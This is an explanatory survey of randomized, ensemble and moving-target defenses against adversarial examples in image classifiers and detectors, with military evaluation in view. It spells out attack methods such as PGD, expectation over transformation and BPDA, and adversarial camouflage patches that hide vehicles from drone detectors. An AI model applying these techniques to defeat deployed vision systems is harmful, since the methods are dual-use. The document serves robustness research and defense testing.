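# Randomized, ensemble and moving-target defenses against adversarial examples, and how to test them for military acceptance

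## What are randomized, ensemble and moving-target defenses, and why do armed forces consider them?

Randomized, ensemble and moving-target defenses are meant to protect a machine-learning model against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Most of these defenses rely on chance. The defender transforms each input at random, adds noise inside the model, draws one of several models to answer each query, or replaces the deployed model from time to time. An attacker who has prepared an input against one version of the system may face a different version. Military researchers are interested in the idea partly because it resembles a technique they already study for protecting computer networks.

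### Adversarial examples and the attacker

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) describes a military case from aerial surveillance. The researchers, some of them from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, computed a colored patch that hides an airplane from YOLOv2, a common object detector, in aerial images. They started with a random pattern, placed it on the airplanes in a batch of images, and adjusted its colors to lower the detector's confidence that an object was present. They repeated this for 200 passes through the training images, rotating and rescaling the patch at each step so that it would work from any direction.

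An adversarial patch one fifth the width and length of the box around the airplane cut the detector's average precision, a summary score of detection quality, to 5.6 percent. Any patch of that size hides part of the airplane, so the researchers also tested a patch of random noise, which cut average precision to 52.3 percent. The gap was larger with patches half as wide, where average precision was 37.8 percent with the adversarial pattern and 94.0 percent with noise. Hiding part of the airplane therefore explains very little of the drop with the smaller adversarial patch. The whole test took place in software, and nobody put a printed patch on a real aircraft.

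In most research on adversarial examples, the attacker may change every pixel, but only up to a small limit called the perturbation budget, written epsilon. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested several defenses with a maximum change of 0.031 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps out of 256, which a person would not notice. With a patch, the attacker can change the covered area freely but must leave the rest of the image alone. Robustness under one kind of limit only partly carries over to another.

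A model's clean accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly when nobody attacks. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A better attack can therefore lower robust accuracy without any change to the model.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference point for the field. It repeats one step:

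$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *xᵗ* the altered image after *t* steps, *y* the correct label and *θ* the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model is. Its gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign, moving every pixel by a small amount *α* in that direction. Π then keeps the total change within *S*, the set of changes that the budget allows.

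Mądry and colleagues also used PGD to build a defense called adversarial training. The developer runs PGD on the training images and teaches the model to classify the altered versions correctly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, their model kept 46 percent accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. A year later, Athalye and colleagues attacked the same kind of model and measured 47 percent accuracy, which supported the original figure. Adversarial training adds no randomness once the model is in use, and it has become the usual baseline for judging randomized defenses.

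The damage an attacker can do also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model and knows how the defense works. If the defense is random, this attacker knows the probabilities but not which value will come up next. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all, and often builds a surrogate, a stand-in model to attack in place of the real one. This works because adversarial examples made on one model tend to fool another, a property called transferability.

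In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a research organization whose clients include the US Department of Defense, measured several steps between these two extremes. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 to 73 percent clean accuracy and attacked it with a one-step relative of PGD.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy left |
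|---|---|
| Every weight of the model | 8% |
| Training data and model design | 10% |
| Model design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither data nor design | 18% |

An attacker with no inside knowledge of the model did nearly as much harm as one with a full copy of it. CIFAR-10 may make the outsider's attack look stronger than it would be on other data, because its images are so alike that anyone's surrogate model will resemble the target. But blurring the outsider's training images raised the defender's accuracy only from 18 to 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues warned that the numbers would differ for other models and advised the Department of Defense to repeat the exercise on its own models.

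A defense can also score well only because its gradients are useless to an attacker. PGD then fails even though adversarial examples still exist, a problem called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partly. Randomness was one cause, because a gradient computed for one random rotation may point the wrong way for the next. They countered it with expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many rotations. An attack like this, designed against a particular defense with knowledge of how it works, is called an adaptive attack.

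### Where chance enters

Each randomized defense samples from a distribution, and the defenses differ in what they sample. One sample, such as a rotation angle or a noise pattern, is called a draw.

Some defenses randomly rotate or resize the input image, or add noise to it, before passing it to an ordinary model. Others randomize the network itself by adding noise to its weights or its activations (the intermediate values it computes), or by switching some of them off. Both kinds need only one trained model, so they are easy to add to an existing system.

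In a randomized ensemble, the defender trains several models, assigns each a fixed probability, and uses those probabilities to draw one model to answer each query. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) proposed such a scheme for image classifiers in *Securing Deep Neural Nets against Adversarial Attacks with Moving Target Defense*.

In a moving-target defense in the strict sense, the set of deployed models itself changes over time. *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) generates a pool of models from a base model and retires the pool after a fixed number of queries. Researchers also use the term loosely, as the title of the paper by Sengupta and colleagues shows. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) treats drawing from three to six models that the attacker already knows as a weak form of the idea, because one adversarial example might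 mislead them all. It describes generating new models on the device as an alternative.

An ordinary, deterministic ensemble runs all its models on every input and averages their outputs or takes a vote, so the same image always gets the same answer. A white-box attacker can treat the averaged ensemble as one large model. A randomized ensemble runs one model, chosen at random, for each query, so the same image may get different answers. If it chooses among three models with equal probability, an adversarial example that fools two of them succeeds two-thirds of the time. An example that fools all three always succeeds, whatever the probabilities.

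Voting is also less reliable when several models or sensors fail together. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car carried a camera, radar and laser ranging, but two of the three systems failed to detect the woman correctly as she walked her bicycle across the road, so a majority vote would have been wrong.

### How serious the threat is in the field

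Before paying for any of these defenses, an armed force would want to know whether an enemy could carry out the attack. The RAND team examined this using a scenario in which one side tries to hide a valuable vehicle from the other side's cameras, radar and signals intelligence. They filmed a Jeep with and without printed patches from a drone at altitudes of up to 400 feet, and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the three detectors. Digitally inserted patches cut detection to nearly zero. Printed patches confused the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer make out the pattern. The team judged that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

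Results for other sensors were similar. Simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that appear as bright spots on radar images, lowered a vehicle detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 percent, but retraining restored it to 56. A sophisticated audio attack reduced speaker identification accuracy from 82 to 70 percent, while lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implies, and that cruder methods often work better.

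One of their supporting arguments is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the detector's errors in different video frames are independent. They calculate that even if a patch fooled the detector in 99 percent of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to track it. But neighboring frames of the same vehicle are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The study also leaves out decoys, and attacks through the defender's own computer network, where an intruder could alter pixels directly and avoid the printing problem.

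The 100-foot limit applies to one camera and one set of patches, and later camouflage research has tried to solve the problem of distance and angle. *VFACamou* (2026) presents a wearable pattern optimized to keep working as a drone changes height and viewpoint, and reports significantly lower detection rates on several detectors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, uses an image generator to produce vehicle camouflage that blends into the surrounding scene.

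Soldiers already try to fool machine vision, but they have used unfamiliar sights, which are simpler than computed adversarial examples. Russia has laid tires on the wings of bombers, and TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes a US military official who says that this gives many computer vision models trouble. In 2026, Russian trucks in Ukraine began to carry zebra stripes. According to *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from the University of Texas Radionavigation Lab, the stripes work because such trucks are unlikely to appear in training data. The experts consulted for Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly.

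### From shuffled addresses to shuffled models

The moving-target idea came from computer security. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), a survey with co-authors from the US Army Research Laboratory, traces it to 1970s work on fault tolerance. That work included n-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that one team's mistake does not make every version fail. A US federal research program on networking took up moving targets explicitly in 2009. The designer has to decide what to move, and how and when to move it.

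The classic moving-target defense changes network addresses. An intruder usually scans a network before attacking it, and a static network leaves plenty of time for that. If the defender shuffles the addresses fast enough, the intruder has to start looking again, as the Army mathematician Terrence Moore explains in the Army Research Laboratory's *New cybersecurity technique keeps hackers guessing* (2021). But shuffling may cause messages to arrive late or not at all, as Moore acknowledges in the laboratory's *Army research lends unique insight into cyber defense* (2020).

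Sandia National Laboratories tested the idea on MIL-STD-1553, the onboard network of many military aircraft, which has only 31 addresses to shuffle. According to Sandia Lab News' *Hackers could try to take over a military aircraft*, a team at Purdue University trained a learning algorithm to predict the next addresses from traffic logs. The algorithm scored 0.9 against the first shuffling routine, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is guesswork. A more dynamic routine lowered the score to 0.2. *Moving Target Defense for Space Systems* (2021) describes a related experiment in which changing addresses cut what an adversary learned by 97 percent. The benefit for networks is therefore measurable, provided that the attacker cannot predict the changes.

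Some of the same institutions have looked at doing this with models. *A Moving Target Defense against Adversarial Machine Learning* (Roy, Chhabra and colleagues, 2019), which has an Army Research Laboratory co-author, proposes switching among classifiers with chosen probabilities. *GARD*, a program of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, seeks defenses that hold against broad categories of attack, because existing ones tend to work only against particular attacks. These efforts show research interest but reveal little about fielded systems. Even the network research described in the Army Research Laboratory's *Army researchers take proactive approach to cybersecurity* (2020) still had to mature before soldiers could use it.

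Moving-target defense is harder to apply to models than to networks. A network address is arbitrary, so if the shuffle is good, knowing the old address reveals nothing about the new one. A replacement image model has to do the same job as its predecessor, usually after training on similar pictures, and it often makes the same mistakes. Much of what an attacker knows about the old model therefore remains useful, though how much depends on the pair of models. Roy and colleagues measured how well attacks transferred among three classifiers of handwritten digits, on a scale where an attack on the model it was made for scores 1.0. Examples made against a logistic regression model scored 0.93 on a support vector machine, another simple classifier, and 0.856 on a neural network. Those made against the support vector machine scored only 0.006 on the neural network. Switching from the support vector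 machine to the neural network therefore helps, but switching from logistic regression to the support vector machine hardly does. In *Toward Effective Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial AI*, a 2021 paper for a military communications conference, Martin, Fan and colleagues tested a moving-target defense for deep-learning models and concluded that success against black-box attackers depends crucially on a lack of transfer between models.

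RAND's trial of a moving-target defense, which Zhang and colleagues call "shelved models", shows that it can reduce accuracy under attack when no model has been stolen. The defender splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, deploys one and keeps the rest in reserve. If an enemy steals the deployed model, the defender swaps in another, which the enemy can attack only as a black box. With three models, each trained on a third of the data, accuracy under that attack was 10 to 12 percent. A single model trained on all the data kept 18 percent under the same attack, and 8 percent if the enemy had stolen it. Shelving therefore gained two to four percentage points after a theft and lost six to eight without one. Zhang and colleagues suggest it only where theft is very likely.

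## How does expectation over transformation defeat a random defense?

A random defense helps when an adversarial example that works on one draw fails on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) searches for examples that work on nearly every draw.

### Objects that fool a classifier from every side

EOT began as a method for attacking physical objects. Ordinary attacks produced images that fooled a classifier on a computer, but the effect often vanished when someone printed the image and photographed it from another angle or in another light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, treated every such change as a random transformation and searched for one image that would survive the whole range of them. Their objective was

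$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x'))\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[d(t(x'),t(x))\right]<\epsilon$$

Here *x* is the original image and *x′* the altered one. *T* is the distribution of transformations, and *t* is one draw from it, such as a rotation by 12 degrees. *P* is the probability the classifier gives to a wrong class the attacker chose, and 𝔼 is the average over all draws. *d* is the distance between the two images after the transformation, as the classifier receives them. In practice, the researchers replaced the fixed limit with a penalty that grew with the visible difference.

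They first altered 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, and tested each one under 1,000 new random draws of rotation, scale, brightness, noise and position. On average, the classifier chose the attacker's class in 96.4 percent of the draws and the correct class in 0.9 percent. For solid objects, each draw wrapped a color pattern around a computer model of the object and rendered it from a random viewpoint. They then 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make the classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs taken from many sides, the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 and a turtle in 2. It labeled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

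A wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the image, and for some ranges no adversarial example works. For example, if a transformation replaced every pixel with a random value, no adversarial example could work, but no classifier could recognize the image either.

A defense that rotates its input at random poses much the same problem for an attacker as a camera at an unknown angle. The attacker only has to use the defender's distribution of rotations as *T*, so the 2017 paper concludes that random input transformations are not secure. But the turtle attack had no strict perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues' 2018 study of nine defenses examined whether EOT could also beat a random defense within a small, fixed budget.

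### Averaging the gradient

Against a defense, the attacker usually wants to raise the average loss over all draws. That requires the gradient of an average, which looks hard to compute when the defense has thousands of possible draws. If draw *tₖ* has probability *pₖ*, however, the average is only a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[L(\theta,t(x),y)\right]=\nabla_x\sum_k p_k\,L(\theta,t_k(x),y)=\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x L(\theta,t_k(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\nabla_x L(\theta,t(x),y)\right]$$

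The middle step works because the probabilities do not depend on the image. For a continuous range of draws, such as all angles between two limits, an integral replaces the sum, and the result still holds under mild smoothness conditions.

The right-hand side is an average of ordinary gradients, and the attacker can estimate it from a sample, much as a pollster estimates the opinion of a country. With PGD as the underlying attack and *m* draws per step, the procedure is as follows:

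1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Take *m* new draws from the defense's distribution.
3. For each draw, transform the current image, run the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the untransformed image.
4. Average the *m* gradients.
5. Take an ordinary PGD step, using the sign of the average.
6. Return to step 2 until the loss stops rising, then test the finished image on draws that the attack has not used.

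In a formula, with *s* counting the steps,

$$x^{s+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^s+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(\theta,t_i(x^s),y)\right)\right)$$

This is PGD with an averaged gradient instead of a single one. A step with *m* draws takes *m* times as much computation, so 1,000 steps with 10 draws each require 10,000 gradient computations per image.

The number of draws the attacker needs depends on how much the gradient varies from one draw to the next. Suppose that for a particular pixel the standard deviation of the gradient is five times its mean. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, and if the average of *m* draws roughly follows a normal distribution, the chance that its sign is right is Φ(√*m*/5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One draw gives the right sign about 58 percent of the time, 10 draws about 74 percent, 30 draws about 86 percent and 100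 draws about 98 percent. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the attacker would need four times as many draws for the same reliability.

The attack can succeed even when some gradient signs are wrong, because random errors partly cancel over many steps while the correct part of each step adds up. Ten draws per step can therefore be enough, and a long attack sometimes works with only one.

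### When a step has no usable gradient

The third step of the procedure assumes that the attacker can compute a useful gradient through the transformation, but rounding prevents this. If a defense rounds each color value to one of eight levels, most small changes to a pixel don't change the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. JPEG compression has the same problem because it also rounds.

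Athalye and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 by introducing backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the awkward step *g* exactly as the defender does, and uses a smooth stand-in only when computing the gradient. The simplest stand-in is to pretend that *g* does nothing. For a classifier *f* behind such a step, the gradient at an image *x̂* is then approximately

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

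The attacker transforms the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and applies that gradient to the original pixels. This approximation is reasonable because a defense that cleans an image has to return something close to the original, or the classifier would no longer recognize it.

Other steps need a different stand-in. Thermometer encoding, a non-random defense in the same study, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, and the attackers approximated its sudden jumps with ramps. The defense's developers had measured 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and BPDA reduced it to zero. Using the stand-in for the forward computation as well as the gradient made the attack much weaker or useless, because the attack then targeted a different model from the one deployed. BPDA gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually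 takes more iterations.

When a defense is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker combines the two methods. They run the real transformation for each random draw, approximate each gradient with BPDA, and average the gradients.

### Random resizing and padding

The 2018 study applied these methods to three random defenses. In each case it assumed a white-box attacker, who knew everything about the defense except its next random draw.

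*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), partly funded by the US Office of Naval Research, proposed one of these defenses. The defense adds two random steps before an ordinary classifier. The first resizes a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, and the second pads it with zeros to 331 by 331, which puts the image in a random position. Together, the steps give 12,528 possible patterns. The classifier needs no retraining, and the four networks tested kept between 97.3 and 99.3 percent accuracy on clean images that all four had classified correctly without the defense.

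The researchers tested attackers who did not know about the random steps, attackers who worked on one fixed pattern, and attackers who worked on 21 fixed patterns at once. They used a one-step attack and two iterative attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which look for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. For the network Inception-v3, the defended model kept the following accuracy:

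| Attack | Unaware of the defense | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, largest budget | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The last column shows that an attack overfits when it keeps reusing the same draws. The Carlini-Wagner examples cut accuracy to 0.6 percent on the 21 patterns used to make them, but the model still got 62.9 percent right on random patterns. Both iterative attacks also stop soon after the model's answer changes, which probably makes their examples easy to undo by resizing the image slightly.

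The defense also did well in a public competition that Google Brain ran in 2017, in which independent teams submitted attacks and defenses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the results. Xie's team added the random steps to an adversarially trained model, averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns and flipped the image half the time. The entry came second out of 107 defenses, averaging 92.4 percent accuracy across all the attacks. The adversarially trained model alone scored 77.3 percent and came 56th.

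That average overstates the defense's strength because it included 65 targeted attacks, which had to produce one particular wrong answer and were much weaker than the others. The most effective attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 25.2 percent. The attackers also did not know about the random steps and could not query the defense, so the competition tested only resistance to black-box attacks.

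One competing attack already averaged gradients over random transformations. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, made small random changes to the image's perspective and averaged the gradients over a few of these changes and several classifiers, hoping the attack would also work on unknown models. The averaging seriously weakened Huang's targeted attacks, so Huang submitted those without it. However, the rules allowed about five seconds of computing per image, which left little time for a long attack.

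Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns, but wrote that "this is computationally impossible" and that it "may not even converge." They assumed that the attacker would have to defeat every pattern explicitly, whereas EOT averages over a sample of them. As in a poll, the precision of the average depends mainly on the sample size and the spread of the values, and hardly at all on how many patterns exist.

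In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used new random draws at every step of their attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero. Their budget was 0.031, somewhat smaller than the 10/255 (about 0.039) used in the attack that had left accuracy at 32.8 percent. They also made the classifier give a wrong answer of their choosing for every image, which is harder than causing any mistake.

They counted an adversarial example as a success only if the model misclassified it 10 times out of 10, with a new random draw each time. An example that fools the model on 90 percent of draws passes this test only about 35 percent of the time, and one that fools it on 99 percent passes about 90 percent of the time. Accuracy of 0.0 percent under this rule means that the examples worked on practically every draw, so keeping the next draw secret gave the defender almost no protection.

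### Random crops, patches and pruned activations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried to remove the adversarial change from the image before classifying it. They tested five transformations, three of them random:

- **Cropping and rescaling** cuts 30 random pieces out of the image, enlarges them and averages the predictions.
- **Total variance minimization** keeps a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image that fits them.
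- **Image quilting** rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, choosing each patch at random from the ten closest matches in a database of a million.

The remaining two, JPEG compression and rounding to fewer color levels, involve no chance.

In their tests, the attacker sometimes had the classifier's weights but never knew about the transformation. After the researchers retrained the classifier on transformed images, the defended system correctly classified up to half of the adversarial images, even when the attacker had the retrained weights. They concluded that randomness was "particularly crucial" for a strong defense. They also found quilting and total variance minimization especially promising because an attacker could not easily differentiate through them.

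The 2018 attack used EOT against the random crops, BPDA against JPEG compression and rounding, and both methods together against the other two defenses. It reduced accuracy to zero at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, where their best defenses had kept over 60 percent accuracy. The study gives this budget as 0.005 per pixel in one place and 0.05 in another. The smaller value better fits the study's description of the change as 1 percent of the image's overall magnitude.

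The last of the three random defenses changes the network and leaves the image alone. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, started from game theory, where a player facing an opponent who knows the strategy often does best by choosing moves at random. In each layer of the network, their method samples activations with probabilities proportional to their size:

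$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k|h_k|}$$

Here *hⱼ* is the value of activation *j*. The method draws *r* activations with replacement and sets those never drawn to zero. It divides each of the others by its probability of being drawn at least once, 1 − (1 − *pⱼ*)ʳ, which keeps each activation's expected value unchanged. Large activations are nearly always kept, so clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls only from 89.8 percent to 83.3 percent.

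Dhillon and colleagues averaged over draws when they attacked their own defense, using up to 1,000 draws in a one-step attack and 10 draws per step in an iterative attack. At a perturbation budget of 4/256, the iterative attack left the defended network with 76.7 percent accuracy, against 31.0 percent for the undefended network. But examples made on the undefended network lowered the defended network's accuracy further, to 50.8 percent. An attacker who knows the defense should do at least as well as one who ignores it, so this was a sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the result to the noise and computation involved in attacking a random model.

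Athalye and colleagues also used 10 draws per step in 2018, and cut accuracy to 9 percent at a budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031. Dhillon's team had measured 76.7 percent at almost the same budget as the first, though on a different network. Athalye and colleagues attribute that earlier result to a one-step attack that did not average, but Dhillon's team had also run an iterative attack, so averaging alone cannot explain the gap. That iterative attack took four steps at this budget, whereas the 2018 attacks took between 100 and 10,000. Athalye's team also fixed a numerical fault in which dividing by very small survival probabilities made the gradients explode.

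Extra steps seem to have been a better use of computing time than extra draws. Dhillon's team estimated that 1,000 draws for a single step would take about six hours for 512 images on eight graphics processors. The same number of gradient computations would allow 100 steps with 10 draws each.

The attack on activation pruning also succeeded with only an approximate gradient. The pruning probabilities depend on the activations, and therefore on the image, so averaging the gradients over random draws leaves out a term of the true gradient. When an attack counted as successful only if all 10 answers were wrong, accuracy was below 10 percent at a budget of 0.031, so the success of a few examples still depended on the random draw.

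### Confirmation on other tasks and with other attacks

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, found the same pattern in semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, for example to separate a road from the vehicles on it. They took the most robust network they had tested and applied one of four random transformations to its input: JPEG compression at a random quality, blurring by a random amount, random color changes, or conversion to gray with random weights for the three color channels.

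All four transformations made the network substantially more robust against an attacker who ignored them, and compression and blurring helped most. The researchers then averaged the gradient over 10 draws and, as in BPDA, computed gradients as if compression did nothing. Against this attack, compression and blurring helped only marginally, and the other two did not help at all.

They also tested examples made for one transformation against another. Those made for compression or blurring worked poorly against color changes and grayscale conversion, which shows how much EOT depends on a good model of the defender's distribution. Examples made for grayscale conversion transferred best to the other transformations.

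Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) broke random resizing without using the model's gradients. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, they nudged the image in random directions and used the changes in the classifier's scores to decide which way to move. Accuracy fell from 36 percent to below 1 percent with a budget of 2 steps out of 255, a quarter of the budget in the EOT attack. The defense was therefore weak against more than one attack method.

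Since these results, EOT has become a routine check on new random defenses. *DRIFT* (2025) describes EOT and BPDA as the known ways to bypass random and non-differentiable transformations, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) includes EOT in the tests of its own randomized model.

Researchers also use a version that does not require a copy of the model. The attacker sends the same image several times, averages the returned scores, and uses the average to guide a black-box attack. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports success rates on CIFAR-10 of almost 80 percent against one earlier random defense and about 70 percent against two others. The paper's own defense, which multiplies the classifier's raw scores by a random factor, held up better, and a wider range of factors forced the attacker to average over more queries. With 10 queries per step and 1,000 steps, the attacker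 sends 10,000 queries for one image, so a query limit can hinder this attacker but not one who has a copy of the model.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tries to withstand averaging by misleading the attacker in a fixed direction. It argues that random defenses mainly add variance to what the attacker sees, and averaging removes variance. A constant bias remains however many answers the attacker averages.

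## Do more, or more complicated, random transformations help?

If random rotation fails, a defender can widen the range of angles or combine rotation with blurring, noise and a dozen other changes. The attacker must then average over more random draws. But heavier transformations also make images harder for the defender's own model to recognize, so developers retrain the model on transformed images, and retraining removes much of the protection.

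### When an ordinary attack is enough

Many random defenses are so weak that an attacker can break them without EOT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues reran published attacks on five defenses. With EOT, all five attacks had succeeded on 100 percent of the images. The reruns used only one random draw per step, which turns EOT back into an ordinary attack.

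| Defense | Gradient computations with EOT | Without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activations | 100,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Athalye and colleagues broke the defenses based on random cropping, resizing and pruning in 2018. The network with discontinuous activations keeps only the largest values in each layer. It is deterministic, but earlier attackers had smoothed out its gradients by averaging over random changes to the image. The statistical detector rejects images whose classification changes too little when noise is added.

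An ordinary attack can work because it also averages over random draws. The defense makes a new draw at each step, and the attack adds the steps together. If the steps are so small that the image hardly changes, 100 of them have much the same effect as one larger step based on 100 draws.

In the earlier example, one draw gives the right sign for a pixel about 58 percent of the time. With one draw per step, about 58 of 100 steps go the right way and 42 the wrong way, for a net movement of 16 steps in the right direction. Chance typically shifts that total by about 10 steps either way, so the pixel ends up on the right side of its starting point about 95 percent of the time. Averaging 100 draws before choosing a sign is only slightly better, giving the right answer about 98 percent of the time.

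This works less well with large steps, because a wrong step moves the image to where the earlier gradients no longer apply. Gao and colleagues used smaller steps in three of their five attacks, and more steps in two. The attack on random resizing needed neither. It used a step of 0.1 and a budget of 0.031. If both figures are on the same scale, each step was larger than the whole range in which a pixel could move, so it overwrote the step before, and the gradient from a single draw must have been good enough by itself.

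In a controlled comparison, an attack that sampled five random rotations per step and an attack that sampled one worked equally well when each could compute 50 gradients per image. The defense rotated each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. The first attack took ten steps and the second took 50, and both fooled the model on every image. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong answer, both succeeded 99.0 percent of the time.

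EOT becomes useful when the random draws differ more. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every pixel and gave the attacker a fixed number of gradient computations. At a noise level of 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, ordinary PGD did well if it ran long enough. At 0.5, 100 steps with 10 draws each produced the attacker's chosen answer for 40.3 percent of images, while 1,000 steps with one draw each did so for 34.8 percent. They advise testers to tune an ordinary attack before trying more complicated ones. A tester who starts with EOT and succeeds may not notice that a much less capable attacker would also have succeeded.

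### The Barrage of Random Transforms

These results suggest that a defender needs much more randomness, which an earlier defense had tried to provide. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) assembled 25 image transformations, such as adding noise, reducing color precision and disturbing the image's frequencies. For each image, the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) picks up to ten of them and applies them in random order with random settings. The researchers could defeat every transformation individually, but hoped that no single change to an image would defeat the combination.

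Choosing ten transformations in order from 25 gives about 12 trillion sequences, not counting their random settings. As with the 12,528 patterns of random resizing, the number of sequences matters less to an attacker than how much the gradients differ from one sequence to another.

NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, an account of the project by its researchers, gives these results on ImageNet:

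| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 with 5 transformations | 65% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 with 10 transformations | 65% | 36% |

The researchers described this as a 24-fold improvement (36 divided by 1.5). The ratio is large mainly because the baseline was close to zero, and the two models were also different networks. The correct class was among the model's five best guesses 57 percent of the time, up from 5.5 percent, which is about a tenfold increase. The defense also lowered clean accuracy by 11 percentage points.

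The researchers used both BPDA and EOT. They reported that attackers could never produce a chosen wrong answer once the defense used ten transformations, and that running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on an NVIDIA DGX server. Their 40 iterations of EOT, which they called unheard of, were not a large number, whether the figure counts draws or steps. The 2018 attack on random resizing had used 30 draws at each of 1,000 steps.

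Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested BaRT again. Its developers helped with the details but could not release their code or model, so the team rebuilt the defense and trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with the original 36 percent. The attack took 40 steps with a budget of 16/255, and only the method of computing gradients changed:

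| How the attacker gets the gradient | Nearly complete BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| A trained network imitates most transformations (BPDA) | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Treat each transformation as if it did nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, BPDA elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact gradients throughout | – | 26.1% |

Raff's team had relied on trained imitations of the transformations, which were the weakest attack method in the table. Assuming that each transformation does nothing worked better, and using exact gradients worked better still. Changing only the attack method lowered accuracy from 52 to 25 percent, with the same model, budget and number of steps.

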